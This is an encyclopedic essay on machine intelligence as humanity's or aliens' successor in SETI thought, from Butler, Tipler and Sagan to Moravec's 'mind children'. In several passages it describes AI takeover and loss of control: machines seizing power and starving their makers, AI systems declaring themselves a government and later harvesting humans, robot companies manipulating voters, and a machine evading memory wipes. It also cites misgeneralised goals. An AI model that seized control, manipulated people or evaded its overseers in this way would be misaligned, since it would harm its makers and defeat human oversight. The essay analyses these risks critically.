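# Artificial intelligence as successor or "mind child" in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence

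## SETI, machine intelligence and the meanings of "successor"

The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) is the branch of astronomy that looks for signs of technology beyond Earth. For several decades, some scientists and historians who write about it have argued that the intelligence behind such signs would probably be artificial, because a technological species sooner or later builds thinking machines that outlast it. Some writers call these machines successors or descendants. Others call them "mind children", after the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. These terms, borrowed from family life and inheritance, suggest that the makers pass something on. But a machine could become dominant on a planet without inheriting anything its builders would have wanted it to have.

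Most searches since 1960 have listened for radio signals. *The Case for Technosignatures* (Wright, Haqq-Misra and colleagues, 2022) points out that a signal only about one hertz wide would be strong evidence because only technology produces one. The field has since widened to include other technosignatures, the astronomer Jill Tarter's word for the detectable effects of any technology. *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026) catalogues proposals that range from looking for probes near Earth to looking for artificial gases in a planet's atmosphere and structures around whole stars. A technosignature need not be a deliberate message, and its makers may be long extinct. No search has yet confirmed a technosignature.

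### The Drake equation and L

In 1961 the radio astronomer Frank Drake needed an agenda for a small meeting at Green Bank, West Virginia, on whether such searches had any chance of success. He wrote one in the form of an equation, a history that CUNY's *The Drake Equation and the Fermi Paradox* recounts:

N = R* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

The definitions below follow the SETI Institute's *SETI 101*.

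- N is the number of civilisations in the Milky Way whose emissions are detectable.
- R* is the number of stars suitable for intelligent life that form each year. Drake began with a value of 1, and recent estimates run from 2 to 16.
- f_p is the fraction of those stars that have planets.
- n_e is the number of planets per system with an environment suitable for life.
- f_l is the fraction of suitable planets on which life appears.
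- f_i is the fraction of living planets on which intelligence emerges.
- f_c is the fraction of intelligent species that develop detectable technology.
- L is the average number of years for which they go on producing detectable signs.

Astronomers know the first three factors on the right reasonably well, and they have found more than 6,000 planets around other stars. Earth is the only example for every factor from f_l onwards. Drake's figure for N changed each time he thought about it, according to National Geographic's *Why alien hunters have spent 60 years finding new solutions*. He put it somewhere between one and a billion, maybe around 10,000.

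L, the lifetime of a technosignature, matters most for the argument about machines. *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures* (Balbi and Ćirković, 2021) combines all the other factors into a single rate of appearance, Γ, so that N = ΓL. If that rate has been constant, then N = N_tot × L/T_G, where N_tot is the number of technosignatures that have ever existed in the Galaxy and T_G is the Galaxy's age, about ten billion years. For one technosignature to be detectable today, a hundred million must have arisen over the Galaxy's history if L is 100 years, roughly as long as humans have used radio, but only ten if L is a billion years.

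Balbi and Ćirković also simulated a million technosignatures within 1,000 light years of Earth. They gave every order of magnitude of duration, up to a billion years, the same probability, and kept only the cases whose signals could be arriving now. Those that remained were overwhelmingly long-lived. This result depends on the assumed distribution of durations, which they chose because the true distribution is unknown. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) disputes that assumption for technosignatures that need a continuing supply of energy. Where energy use grows with duration, long-lived technosignatures should be rarer than short-lived ones. This weakens the case for expecting very old signals but does not affect the case for passive relics.

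Wright and colleagues observe that automation and artificial intelligence could keep technology working long after its creators have gone, so a limit on the life of a species need not limit L. But authors often conflate two meanings of L, how long a civilisation lasts and how long others can detect it, and these may differ greatly. *SETI's blind spot* (2026) models technology that grows exponentially through the range our instruments can detect. The detectable period is then (1/α) ln(K_max/K_min), where α is the yearly growth rate and K_min and K_max are the bottom and top of the detectable range. If technology doubles every five years, this period is about a century. For a postbiological civilisation, one that has moved from living bodies to machines, the paper assumes an α of at least 1 per year and gets a detectable period of less than about twenty years, even if the civilisation lasts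 a billion years.

### The Fermi paradox

The longer civilisations last, the harder it is to explain why we have found no sign of them. The physicist Enrico Fermi is said to have asked over lunch, "Where is everybody?", and the puzzle is named after him. Ćirković (2009), in *Fermi's Paradox*, reduces it to two premises: there are no extraterrestrials in the Solar System, and they have had more than enough time to get here. Estimates of the time needed to settle the Galaxy range from one million to 100 million years. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the median Earth-like planet in the Galaxy is nearly two billion years older.

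The shortest estimates assume self-reproducing probes, spacecraft that mine local material at each star to build copies of themselves, multiplying exponentially. One civilisation that launched them would be enough. The astronomer Michael Hart and the physicist Frank Tipler concluded, in 1975 and 1980 respectively, that humanity is alone. Vidal and colleagues call that inference flawed because people have barely begun to search for probes or traces of past visits. The objection is fair, since a lack of sightings does not show that nothing is there, but it does not change the estimated timescales.

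### Three histories with the same ending

The postbiological hypothesis is the claim that most intelligence in the universe is now machine intelligence. It is based on the idea that other civilisations may be millions or billions of years older than ours, while going from radio to thinking machines may take only centuries. *Imagining the Alien* (2026) restates the underlying premise that intelligence need not be biological in origin.

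In *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, Dick (2003) defines a postbiological universe as one in which most intelligent life "has evolved beyond flesh and blood intelligence". The phrase "evolved beyond" could describe at least three different events.

One meaning of "successor" is offspring. The inhabitants of a planet build new minds, separate from their own, and leave the world to them. The physicist Max Tegmark calls a hopeful version of this the "descendants" scenario, in which "AIs replace humans, but give us a graceful exit" (quoted by Porter).

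A merger is different because the original minds are supposed to carry on. People move into machines by uploading, which reproduces the workings of a brain in a computer, or by replacing their parts a few at a time. There is an old dispute over whether an upload would be the same person or a copy. If it is a copy, the original person dies and the upload is their offspring. A merger also does not have to include everybody. In two of the Tegmark scenarios summarised in *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), uploads and cyborgs live peacefully beside ordinary humans.

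In a takeover the machines gain the leading place against their makers' wishes, or with no regard to them.

The inhabitants of a hypothetical planet build radio transmitters and, three hundred years later, machines that think better than they do. They might raise the machines as heirs, have fewer children in each generation, and die out peacefully. They might instead replace their failing organs, and then their neurons, until they have no flesh left but still remember growing up in it. Or the machines might stop taking orders, seize the power stations and let the inhabitants starve. A thousand years after the first transmitter, the planet looks the same in every case, run by machines that have covered a barren moon with solar collectors.

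An astronomer on Earth who detected the collectors in the moon's reflected light could not tell which history had produced them. She might have a better chance if she were watching during the changeover; Balbi and Ćirković mention one study of whether a civilisation's extinction would itself leave detectable signs. After the changeover, both histories would leave the same evidence. Vidal and colleagues define L as the average lifetime of any technosignature, partly because later technologies might change so much that the link with the parent civilisation disappears. By that definition, L is the same in both histories, because the starvation of the inhabitants does not shorten it. An argument that machine civilisations last a long time is therefore no evidence that their makers fared well.

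### Alignment, inheritance and displacement

Research on present-day AI has terms for some of what astronomers cannot observe about alien machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines alignment as the propensity of an AI system to use its capabilities "in line with human intentions, values, or norms". Misalignment is a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society. On another planet, the machines' makers would take the place of humans in these definitions.

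A system can appear aligned when it isn't. In one experiment the report describes, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The researchers had rewarded it for reaching the coin, but it had learned to go to the location, and no one could have detected the difference from its earlier scores.

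Aligning an AI with its operator's intentions is also different from aligning it with values. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) notes that an AI that merely does what its operator intends may be inadequate once it works at superhuman speed, because nobody can direct it moment by moment and it would have to make sound decisions by default. A successor is the extreme case, because its operators may be dead.

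Value inheritance means that successors hold and act on the values of their makers. It overlaps with alignment but requires more than obedience. An obedient machine is aligned with its owner for as long as the owner gives instructions, but it may have inherited nothing to guide it afterwards. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that today's systems are in roughly this position because they have "acquired preferences", which are learned from outside and called up by context, but lack the "inherent values" that evolution gave living things and that persist when no user is present. The argument is theoretical and concerns current systems, so it does not rule out that a machine could someday be a true heir.

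Involuntary displacement means that the makers lose their place, power or lives without agreeing to it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) reports a distinction by Bales between domination, in which AI systems actively exercise power over people; incapacitation, in which they undermine people's ability to get what they want; and disenfranchisement, in which they play the key role in determining humanity's future. Displacement need not look like a war, since a disenfranchised species might be very comfortable.

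Writers who describe machines as heirs often move between inheriting knowledge, inheriting values and caring about the makers themselves. Any of these can occur without the others. A machine might store every book its makers wrote on ethics and be able to explain them, yet not act on them. Dick separates knowledge from values. His machines pass all their knowledge from one generation to the next, but how they would use it "presumably remains a value question no less than for humans". Values might also survive a catastrophe that destroyed the libraries, leaving machines that refuse to be cruel without knowing where the rule came from. A successor could also look after its makers devotedly, as a keeper looks after an animal, without sharing their knowledge or values.

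The makers could suffer even if their machines inherited their values perfectly. A species that cleared weaker animals off any land it wanted could build machines with the same attitude, and those machines would treat their makers as the weaker animals.

### Four questions for any account of a successor

These distinctions give four questions to put to any text that predicts or welcomes machine successors.

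1. *What continues?* It may be the original minds, a culture, or only the transmitters and factories. "Civilisation" can cover all of these, so a claim that civilisation survives needs unpacking before it is good news for anyone.

2. *What is passed on?* An author who shows that machines would keep their makers' knowledge has not yet said anything about values, or about how the machines would treat the makers.

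3. *What keeps it in place?* Successors that redesign themselves may change their values over many generations, which is value drift. On the timescales of SETI, a value has to survive perhaps a billion years of copying and improvement. Some authors offer a mechanism for this, and others simply assume that what starts out in the machines stays there.

4. *Who agreed?* Agreement might come from everyone, from a majority, or from the engineers who built the machines, and it might come before the handover or only afterwards. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a story in which two AI systems announce that they are the new government. More than a few per cent of humanity accept them, but less than half. A world war follows, and the side that accepted wins it with the systems' help. The survivors lead pleasant, well-entertained lives, and many of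 them fall in love with AI companions. A poll taken in those years might well have found a contented majority. Later, when the economy no longer needs people, the systems begin harvesting them for building materials and fuel.

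## Machine successors in SETI before 1988

The idea that machines might come to rule their makers is almost a century older than the first radio search. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, published a letter called "Darwin among the Machines" in a Christchurch newspaper. He applied Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, published less than four years earlier, to engines and clocks. Butler wrote that machines were improving far faster than animals ever had, and that people were growing more subservient to them every day because more and more people spent their lives tending them. He called the machines our "successors" and expected them to keep people much as people keep horses and dogs. He thought people might well live more comfortably that way, but he ended by calling for the destruction of every machine. The letter is partly a joke, but it describes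 how people could lose control without any revolt, by depending on machines that they then have to look after.

### MacGowan and Ordway's dilemma

A century later, MacGowan and Ordway (1966), in *Intelligence in the Universe*, applied the same worry to other planets. Frederick Ordway was a space scientist who also advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He and Roger MacGowan argued that any biological society that develops highly intelligent automata must accept that the automata will control it. They thought a society could avoid this only by keeping its machines less intelligent than itself or by erasing their memories.

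The argument moves from intelligence to control, but a machine might prove theorems better than anyone alive and still have no say in where the next road goes. It would gain control only if it wanted control and could take it, or if its makers handed control over. The claim is more convincing if the makers hand it over. Suppose a society builds a machine to plan its harvests, and nine years in ten the machine's plan is better than the ministry's. Officials can overrule it, but when they do, they are usually wrong and people go hungry. After fifty years no official dares to overrule it and nobody at the ministry remembers how to plan a harvest, even though the machine has never disobeyed an order.

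Dull machines would prevent this, but they would also mean giving up the better harvests. Everyone would have to hold back at once, since a city with clever machines would soon outproduce its neighbours. Wiping memories addresses a different danger, that a machine will gather knowledge and make plans over many years. But a machine that can work out that it would do better without its keepers can work it out again after a wipe, and it might have left itself a note. Regular wiping would also destroy the experience that made the machine useful.

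The dilemma leaves out a highly intelligent machine that shares its makers' goals. Such a machine might run the whole society, and its people might be glad of it, so the word "must" is too strong. It is easier to defend the weaker conclusion that makers who cannot rely on their machines' values have few other safeguards, and that the obvious ones are expensive.

*Intelligent Life in the Universe*, published the same year, also has a chapter on artificial intelligence. The Soviet astrophysicist Iosif Shklovskii wrote the Russian original, and the American astronomer Carl Sagan expanded it for English readers. They anticipate artificial beings that hardly differ from people, except that they are more advanced, live longer and can improve themselves. They suggest that the division between natural and artificial intelligence may eventually lose its meaning. This prospect is much gentler than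 MacGowan and Ordway's, because neither group can rule the other if nobody can tell makers from machines. But the division might take centuries to fade, and the question of control would arise in the meantime.

Shklovskii and Sagan's book became a standard work, while *Intelligence in the Universe* did not. Fame was probably part of the reason, since Shklovskii was already a leading astrophysicist and Sagan became the best-known astronomer in the United States. Their book also gave astronomers more to do, because they could listen for radio messages from an old civilisation, whereas a prediction about who rules a distant planet would not help them point a telescope. Dick, who revived the idea of machine successors in 2003, similarly argues that SETI generally neglected it because researchers wanted to search with the technology they had and so preferred aliens whose technology resembled ours.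 In a single line, he credits MacGowan and Ordway with broaching the subject.

### Tipler's obedient probes

Neither of MacGowan and Ordway's precautions would suit a machine that has to look after itself for ten thousand years between stars, because it would have to be intelligent and nobody would be there to wipe its memory. Frank Tipler's argument that humanity is alone in the Galaxy depended on such machines.

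Self-reproducing spacecraft were an old idea by 1980. *More Recent Developments*, a history of the subject, traces them to the physicist J. D. Bernal, who proposed one in 1929, and credits the computer scientist Michael Arbib with stressing how fast they would multiply. Tipler's contribution was to ask why none had arrived. His 1980 paper, as quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026), suggests that a probe could make itself known by putting a "Drink Coca-Cola" sign a thousand miles across in orbit around an inhabited planet. Further probes would leave for other stars automatically, "with no further expense to the original species".

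Tipler set out the scheme at greater length in a book with the astronomer John Barrow, *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (Barrow and Tipler, 1986). Their probe carries a universal constructor with human-level intelligence, a machine that can build any device given materials and a program. They expected humanity to have one within a century. A chemical rocket that swung past Jupiter and the Sun could send the probe off at about 90 kilometres per second, fast enough to reach a nearby star in 10,000 to 100,000 years. Asteroids and comets there would supply the material for its copies. If one probe in 10,000 failed, the chance of losing all three of an initial three would be one in a trillion, so three would be enough to begin with, at a cost of about $30 billion. The copies would cover the Galaxy within 300 million years.

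From this Barrow and Tipler derived a limit on the least-known factors in the Drake equation. If Earth is typical, a technological species takes about 5 billion years to evolve, and its probes take another 0.3 billion to reach everyone else. By their count, roughly 10¹¹ stars in the Galaxy are older than that. Since no probe is here, the chance that a given star produces a probe-launching species should be at most about 1 in 10¹¹. With f_p between 0.1 and 1 and n_e equal to 1, this gives

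f_l × f_i × f_c ≤ 10⁻¹⁰

and humanity is probably alone. The limit applies to all communicating civilisations only if all of them go on to launch probes. A civilisation that was afraid of its own machines might not.

For most of Barrow and Tipler's chapter on extraterrestrials, the probes follow instructions and give no one reason to fear them. They explore, report home and accept new designs by radio, so Barrow and Tipler say that a probe could never become obsolete. The probes could also produce members of the original species by building an egg cell from stored genetic information and having robots raise the child in a space station. The makers remain "the intelligent species which controls the von Neumann probe". Other writers of the time also treated such machines as stand-ins for their makers. In *The Great Silence*, Brin (1983) wrote of space-faring species "or their machine surrogates".

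This control would probably be very limited. A probe a hundred light-years from home would wait two hundred years for the answer to a question, so it would have to decide almost everything for itself. Its makers could only hope that it decided as they would have.

### The fear of runaway copies

Tipler put his case to physicists in April 1981 in a short article, "Extraterrestrial beings do not exist". In March 1982, *Physics Today* printed a batch of replies under the heading *Extraterrestrial intelligence*. Frank Drake objected to the cost. He calculated that a probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would need as much energy as the United States produced in a century, and he doubted that anyone would pay for a slower one that took 100,000 years to accomplish anything. Tipler answered that his probes were the slow kind and would cost between $3 billion and $30 billion each.

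The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford argued that self-copying probes would be dangerous even if rockets became cheaper. Copying errors and cosmic rays would damage their programs, and some probes might end up with different motivations. They might compete with their makers for raw materials, or come home deranged and destroy the biosphere. He thought a society that could plan thousands of years ahead would foresee this and keep its machines within a few hundred parsecs (about a thousand light-years) of home. Eric Jones and Barham Smith of Los Alamos agreed with Tipler that humanity might be the Galaxy's first technological species, but they found his machines silly. They objected to being succeeded even by machines that worked perfectly, and asked why any product of Darwinian evolution would "gift the Galaxy to a swarm of sentient machines" when it could send its own kind.

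Carl Sagan and the physicist William Newman made the best-known reply in 1983, in "The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence". They argued that no sensible civilisation would build self-reproducing probes, because such probes are too much like viruses. As Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* summarises the argument, the probes would endanger their creators and every other species they met. *Fermi paradox paper touching on FAI* explains that a mutation might permit and motivate the probes to wipe out the home world, or might remove the limit on their reproduction, after which they would turn all the matter in the Galaxy into more probes.

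Even rare copying errors matter when probes reproduce themselves. If one copy in a million lost the instruction to stop reproducing, a population that doubled each generation could be expected to produce its first faulty probe after about twenty generations, when it reached a million. That probe's offspring would keep multiplying after the others had stopped as their makers intended. Starting from a single probe of a thousand tons, fewer than 120 doublings would produce a mass equal to a hundred billion Suns. Real probes would spread more slowly because they would have to travel to find material, but the faulty line would still outgrow all the others, even if nobody had designed it badly or meant any harm.

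The argument explains the empty sky only if every civilisation is prudent. *Self-replicating probes are a reliable strategy for ETI* (2024) makes this point and also denies that the machines must evolve, since engineers could reduce the mutation rate as far as they liked. *Prospect of von Neumann probes and the implications for the Sagan-Tipler debate* describes a cap on replication, modelled on the limit to how often an animal cell can divide, but a cap would help only if copying preserved it. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, cites Sagan and Newman's warning, but his model still assumes that the makers keep "termination authority" over every probe.

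The two sides also disagreed about how much depended on motives. In a letter to The New York Review of Books in December 1986, Tipler wrote that his calculations and Sagan's agreed that a civilisation that set out to fill the Galaxy would do so in less than a billion years. If he was right, Sagan could explain the absence of visitors only if every civilisation had chosen not to do this. Drake, however, took Newman and Sagan's earlier work on colonisation to show that the process would last about as long as the Galaxy has existed, so the absence of visitors would be unsurprising whatever civilisations wanted.

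### Tipler's reply

Barrow and Tipler thought that no advanced civilisation could enforce such restraint. If resources kept getting cheaper relative to wages, as they had for 150 years, a probe would eventually cost no more than a home computer did in the 1980s. Someone would then launch one, even if it were illegal. This is a strong answer to Sagan and Newman, but it makes the danger they described worse, because a civilisation that can't stop private citizens from launching probes can't make them install safeguards either.

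The book nevertheless proposes two safeguards. One is to weave the control program so tightly into the rest of the probe that a copy without it could not reproduce, much as genetic engineers do with laboratory organisms. This would not stop a copy whose program had changed slightly, so that it still reproduced but no longer obeyed. A universal constructor can also, by definition, build any machine for which it has a program, including a probe like itself without the safeguard.

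Alternatively, the probes could found colonies of the original species and be less intelligent than the colonists, who would destroy any probe that got out of control. This matches MacGowan and Ordway's advice to limit the machines' intelligence, but the scheme as a whole depends on probes of human-level intelligence. The colonists would also be in an odd position, since the probes would have manufactured them and robots would have raised them.

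Barrow and Tipler did not expect the probes' makers to use either safeguard. They thought it most likely that the makers would not mind losing control. They argued that a sufficiently advanced probe would be an intelligent being made of metal, and that civilised societies, which had been extending rights to more and more kinds of people, would come to see the probes as fellow beings, "the heirs to the civilization of the naturally evolved species that invented them". On the same pages they also wrote of "machine descendants" and "our intelligent robot descendants". By 1986 at the latest, two years before Moravec's *Mind Children*, Tipler was using family terms for machines he had treated as equipment in his argument.

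In the *New York Review* letter he used this to attack Sagan directly. He argued that an intelligent machine is a person, so stopping it from reproducing is as wrong as stopping a black person from having children. The science writer Martin Gardner, whose hostile review had prompted the letter, wrote only "I'm speechless" in reply.

If the machines are persons, a ban on their reproduction needs a justification, but Sagan and Newman had offered one, the danger to everyone else. Societies that recognise a person's rights still restrain that person from dismantling other people's homes for materials. The argument from rights might show that makers ought to free their machines, but not that doing so would be safe.

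It also leaves open who would do the freeing. Barrow and Tipler write that "the intelligent species might not care", which assumes that a species has a single opinion. A few pages later they criticise other writers for treating advanced civilisations as single individuals with a single set of goals. If probes are as cheap as Barrow and Tipler claim, one enthusiast could make the decision for everybody.

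They give an economic reason, the theory of comparative advantage, for expecting the makers to do well even beside machines that surpass them in every way. Invented numbers can illustrate it. Suppose a robot can make 100 tools or 100 meals in a day, and a person can make one tool or ten meals. To make a tool, the robot gives up one meal and the person gives up ten. If they trade at five meals per tool, the robot gets five meals for a tool it gave up one meal to make, and the person gets a tool for five meals instead of giving up ten to make it, so both gain.

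The theory compares trade with no trade. It assumes that each side keeps its property and can refuse a bargain, and it does not guarantee that the weaker side earns enough to live on. Robots that wanted people's land might do better by taking it than by trading for it. Barrow and Tipler come close to admitting this when they warn that it would be unwise to attack or enslave the robots, and recall that Frankenstein's monster was kind until people treated him cruelly. In that situation, the makers' safety depends on the machines' goodwill. MacGowan and Ordway had described much the same situation twenty years earlier and called it control by automata.

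### What the machines would value

Sagan and Newman argued that copying errors could make a self-replicating probe dangerous whatever values it started with. The only values that mattered were therefore those of the makers, who had to be wise enough not to build such probes. Tipler's probes needed only to follow their program, but the machine heirs described in 1986 would need values of their own because they were supposed to carry on a civilisation.

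Barrow and Tipler base their case for wanting such heirs on physics. In the far future the universe will become either too cold or too hot for human beings to survive, but machines might. *Is the universe an accident?*, a July 1986 review in the Christian Science Monitor, quotes the book's conclusion that through these machines "the values of humankind may thus be transmitted to an arbitrarily distant futurity". The reviewer reasonably asked what the two scientists meant by "the values we care about". The word "thus" is also open to question, because machines could survive without keeping any human values. Whether they kept them would depend on how they were made and what happened to them in the meantime.

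The book itself gives some reason to doubt it. Barrow and Tipler compare the spread of probes to the spread of biological species across islands, and in a later argument they describe natural selection acting on a line of self-reproducing probes until it splits into many "species". They also expect our biological descendants to evolve away from the form of *Homo sapiens*. Selection of this kind favours whatever reproduces best, so probes that spent time at each star working out their makers' wishes would lose ground to probes that no longer did so.

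## Moravec's mind children, 1988 to 1999

Barrow and Tipler discussed machine heirs in a few pages of a long book on cosmology. Two years later Hans Moravec, a roboticist, devoted a whole book to them. He had spent most of the 1970s trying to teach a robot to cross a room. By 1979 it reached its destination three times out of four, taking five hours to travel 90 feet, according to Charles Platt's *Superhumanism*, an interview with Moravec that *Wired* ran in October 1995.

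Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) had been translated into German, Spanish, Japanese, French and Portuguese by 1992, and its title is still in use. *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (Spinney, 2026) opens at a Silicon Valley dinner party where the host told his guests, all of whom worked in AI, that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about procreating biologically, because people could upload their minds instead. However, an upload differs from a child, and Moravec used the term "mind children" for new machines.

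### Two kinds of heredity

Moravec's argument starts from the observation that people inherit genes from their parents, and language, skills and tools from everyone around them. This cultural inheritance changes much faster than the genetic one. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) adds that culture already accounts for far more of the information in a human being than genes do. So far, culture has needed living people to carry it. Once machines can maintain, copy and improve themselves, they can pass it from one generation of machines to the next without people. Moravec called this a "genetic takeover" and wrote that human DNA would no longer be needed.

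Moravec described the outcome in two very different ways. In one 1988 passage, he wrote of a future in which the human race has been swept away by cultural change, "usurped by its own artificial progeny". In another passage, which Brown University's *CS009*, a course on computers and human values, assigned to students for analysis, he called the change a coup and asked whether human minds would be lost in it too. He answered "Perhaps not", since the revolution might liberate minds as well as culture. In *Robot*, Moravec (1999) wrote that intelligent machines will "share our goals and values" and that we can see them as the children of our minds.

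Both descriptions could be true, since an heir can also be a usurper. The first is about who holds the leading place, while the second is about what the new holder wants. The second also grew stronger over the years. In 1991 Moravec wrote of machines "sharing our goals, and being shaped by our values", which is a weaker claim about values than the one in *Robot*, because something can be shaped by our values without holding them. Earlier in the same paper, he predicted that robots would make more and more of their own decisions and so would slowly develop "a volition and purposes of their own".

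The argument from culture also leaves open which values the machines would inherit. Human culture includes the arguments of both abolitionists and slave traders, and machines that inherited all of it would still have to act on one or the other. A theory of inheritance needs to explain how particular values would get into a machine. Moravec based his explanation on how he expected robots to learn.

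### Four generations of robots

Moravec dated the coming machines by estimating how much computing a brain does. He began with the retina, the layer at the back of the eye, because he knew from his own work how many computer instructions the same job takes. It watches about a million small patches of the image and makes about ten detections of an edge or a movement in each patch every second. Each detection takes a program at least 100 instructions, so

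10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).

In *After Life*, Moravec (1989) estimated the whole brain's computing power by multiplying the retina's by 10,000, a compromise between the brain's having about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec (1999) instead used the ratio of their weights, 75,000, and arrived at 100 million MIPS, ten times the earlier figure. Computing power for a given price had been growing a thousandfold every twenty years. At that rate, desktop computers, which in 1989 were a million times too weak by the earlier estimate, should match the brain by about 2030.

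He expected robots to pass through four generations on the way. *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994) gives the dates and the first set of figures below, and the 1999 article gives the second set.

| Generation | Dates | MIPS (1994) | MIPS (1999) | Comparable animal | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000–2010 | 1,000 | 5,000 | Lizard | Moves about and handles objects under fixed programs |
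| Second | 2010–2020 | 30,000 | 100,000 | Mouse | Learns from reward and penalty |
| Third | 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 | Monkey | Simulates its surroundings, including people |
| Fourth | 2030–2040 | 30,000,000 | 100,000,000 | Human | Reasons and generalises |

These figures measure speed, which doesn't determine what a machine wants. Moravec's robots first have wants in the second generation. A first-generation robot follows a fixed list of steps. A second-generation robot has several ways of doing each step, each with a weight that sets how likely the robot is to use it. Separate programs called conditioning modules detect good and bad events and adjust the weights of the robot's recent actions. A collision lowers them, and a quickly finished job raises them. A robot that keeps banging its elbow on a cabinet while it chops beef with its right hand will gradually switch to its left.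 The owner could also train it by saying "good" and "bad". In Moravec's account, the conditioning modules define what the robot likes and dislikes.

The third generation of robots rehearses its tasks in a simulation that includes people's feelings. *After Life* proposes a module that sends a trouble signal whenever the simulation shows someone in distress, which would condition the robot to behave kindly. If someone asked such a robot why there were candles on the table, it might answer that its owner likes candlelit dinners and that it likes to please its owner. The fourth generation can act on instructions as broad as "earn a living" or "make a smarter robot".

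This is much more definite than Barrow and Tipler's account of value inheritance, since it specifies where the values are located and how they affect behaviour. Its weakness is that the module responds only to distress the robot detects. A robot could stop the trouble signal by comforting a crying child, leaving the room or turning its cameras to the wall, and the module would score all three alike. The agent that learned to go to the coin's usual place instead of to the coin failed in a similar way.

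Moravec saw part of the difficulty. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), which describes the scheme at greater length, he warned that the conditioning programs would interact in ways "far too entangled to anticipate accurately" and that some combinations might endanger the people testing them. He wanted manufacturers to test the programs in simulation first. Simulation would catch a robot that drops knives, but it would be less likely to catch one that has learned to look away, unless someone had thought to simulate what the robot was ignoring, such as a child in the next room.

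### Retirement from birth

On Moravec's timetable, robots would do every job better than people by about 2040. He thought this would disrupt the economy first. People could earn a living for a while by entertaining one another, but they would have to buy food and other goods from robot industries that did not need entertainment. Money would accumulate in those industries. In the extreme case, robots would fill warehouses with goods that nobody could afford.

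Shareholders would still collect dividends, but Moravec did not believe a jobless voting majority would tolerate a hereditary class of owners. James Albus, the head of automation at the National Bureau of Standards, had suggested giving every citizen stock in trusts that own the automated industries. Moravec preferred to build on the American social security system. The government would tax robot companies, pay the money out as pensions, and gradually lower the retirement age to birth. In Dike Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, he said he favoured redistribution despite his "free-market reflexes", because there was no point in giving people incentives to compete with machines they could never match. He also wanted international rules to make companies pay taxes to the people of poorer countries.

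The arrangement depends on human control of the government, so robots would have no vote. Moravec had few qualms about keeping minds superior to our own in what he called "disenfranchised bondage". He argued that enslaving a human takes force and constant watchfulness, whereas engineers can build a robot to enjoy the role. Tipler, by contrast, had counted intelligent machines as persons with rights. Moravec's answer deals with the machines' unhappiness, but they would still be slaves, just as a person brought up to love slavery would be.

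The vote may also protect people less than Moravec supposed. The robot companies compete for human customers by building ever more accurate models of human psychology. In *The Age of Robots*, he writes that they end up manipulating people with subtle cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers". He treats this as a consequence of salesmanship, but the customers are also the voters who set the taxes and write the laws. A company that can manipulate people into buying its products can also persuade them to vote for lower corporation tax, without breaking any law.

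People would also have to bargain from a weak position. Moravec expected countries to give way to smaller communities, or tribes, that would tax the companies on their territory. A tribe that taxed too heavily would drive the companies away and lose its income, so tribes would learn to tax less.

### Laws inside the machines

Moravec wanted to control robot companies' goals as well as constrain them from outside through taxes and votes. He expected a robot company to have the same structure as a fourth-generation robot, with powerful programs to make its plans and much simpler conditioning modules to decide which outcomes are desirable. He thought people could write the law into those modules, as an elaborate version of the Three Laws of Robotics, which the novelist Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots to stop them harming people. The companies' version might contain the entire body of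 corporate law, including human rights and limits on monopoly, with weightings to settle conflicts between the rules.

A company built this way would have no desire to cheat and would be "happy to die" rather than break the law. It might still interpret a law creatively, so Moravec allowed for a period of tuning in which people corrected the wording until companies followed the law's spirit. Tuning works when people can tell that something has gone wrong. They would notice if a company kept its customers healthy by locking them indoors, but they might miss a reading of the competition rules that took a superhuman lawyer to devise and did its damage over thirty years.

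Accidents or human malice might also produce a rogue company. The built-in law would contain "police" clauses that would lead other companies to cut off a rogue's supplies or, if necessary, use force against it. Other clauses would make any company that grew too large split into competitors.

Platt told Moravec that this was a second set of rules to fix the failure of the first, and that the system still seemed unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed, and said everything would depend on how people made it. He said writing these laws would be the most important thing humanity ever did and would occupy the best minds of the twenty-first century.

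The value of the police clauses depends on why companies go wrong. If a damaged circuit made one company in a hundred go rogue, ninety-nine working companies would be left to suppress it. But the companies would share the same laws, so a loophole would be open to all of them, and those supposed to suppress a rogue might agree with its reading of the law. Splitting up large companies would not help, because each piece would keep the same clauses.

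Moravec also wanted strict limits on people, because they would have no built-in laws to bind them. Someone who replaced body and brain with machinery could become dangerous, so anyone who went beyond human bounds would have to give up their pension, vote and police protection and leave Earth for good. In exchange, they would get enough money for a homestead in space and complete freedom there.

### One company's journey into space

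*The Age of Robots* follows robot companies off the planet in general terms, and an imaginary company that designs medicines can illustrate the stages. In 2050 it has no human staff, but its customers are human and it pays taxes to the people living around it. Its conditioning modules contain the law against selling poison, so it would dislike the idea of selling one. If the modules failed, other companies would cut off its electricity. Moravec thus describes several means of enforcing human values on Earth, and they back one another up.

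The company has to invent new drugs to keep its customers, but some of the experiments are too dangerous for Earth, where facilities for such work pay high taxes. It launches a small "seed" factory to an asteroid. The seed uses sunlight and local rock to grow into a research division, which sends new designs home and receives market news in return. Human values still reach the division, but now as sales figures. Moravec expected such divisions to keep their terrestrial concerns as long as the parent company did well.

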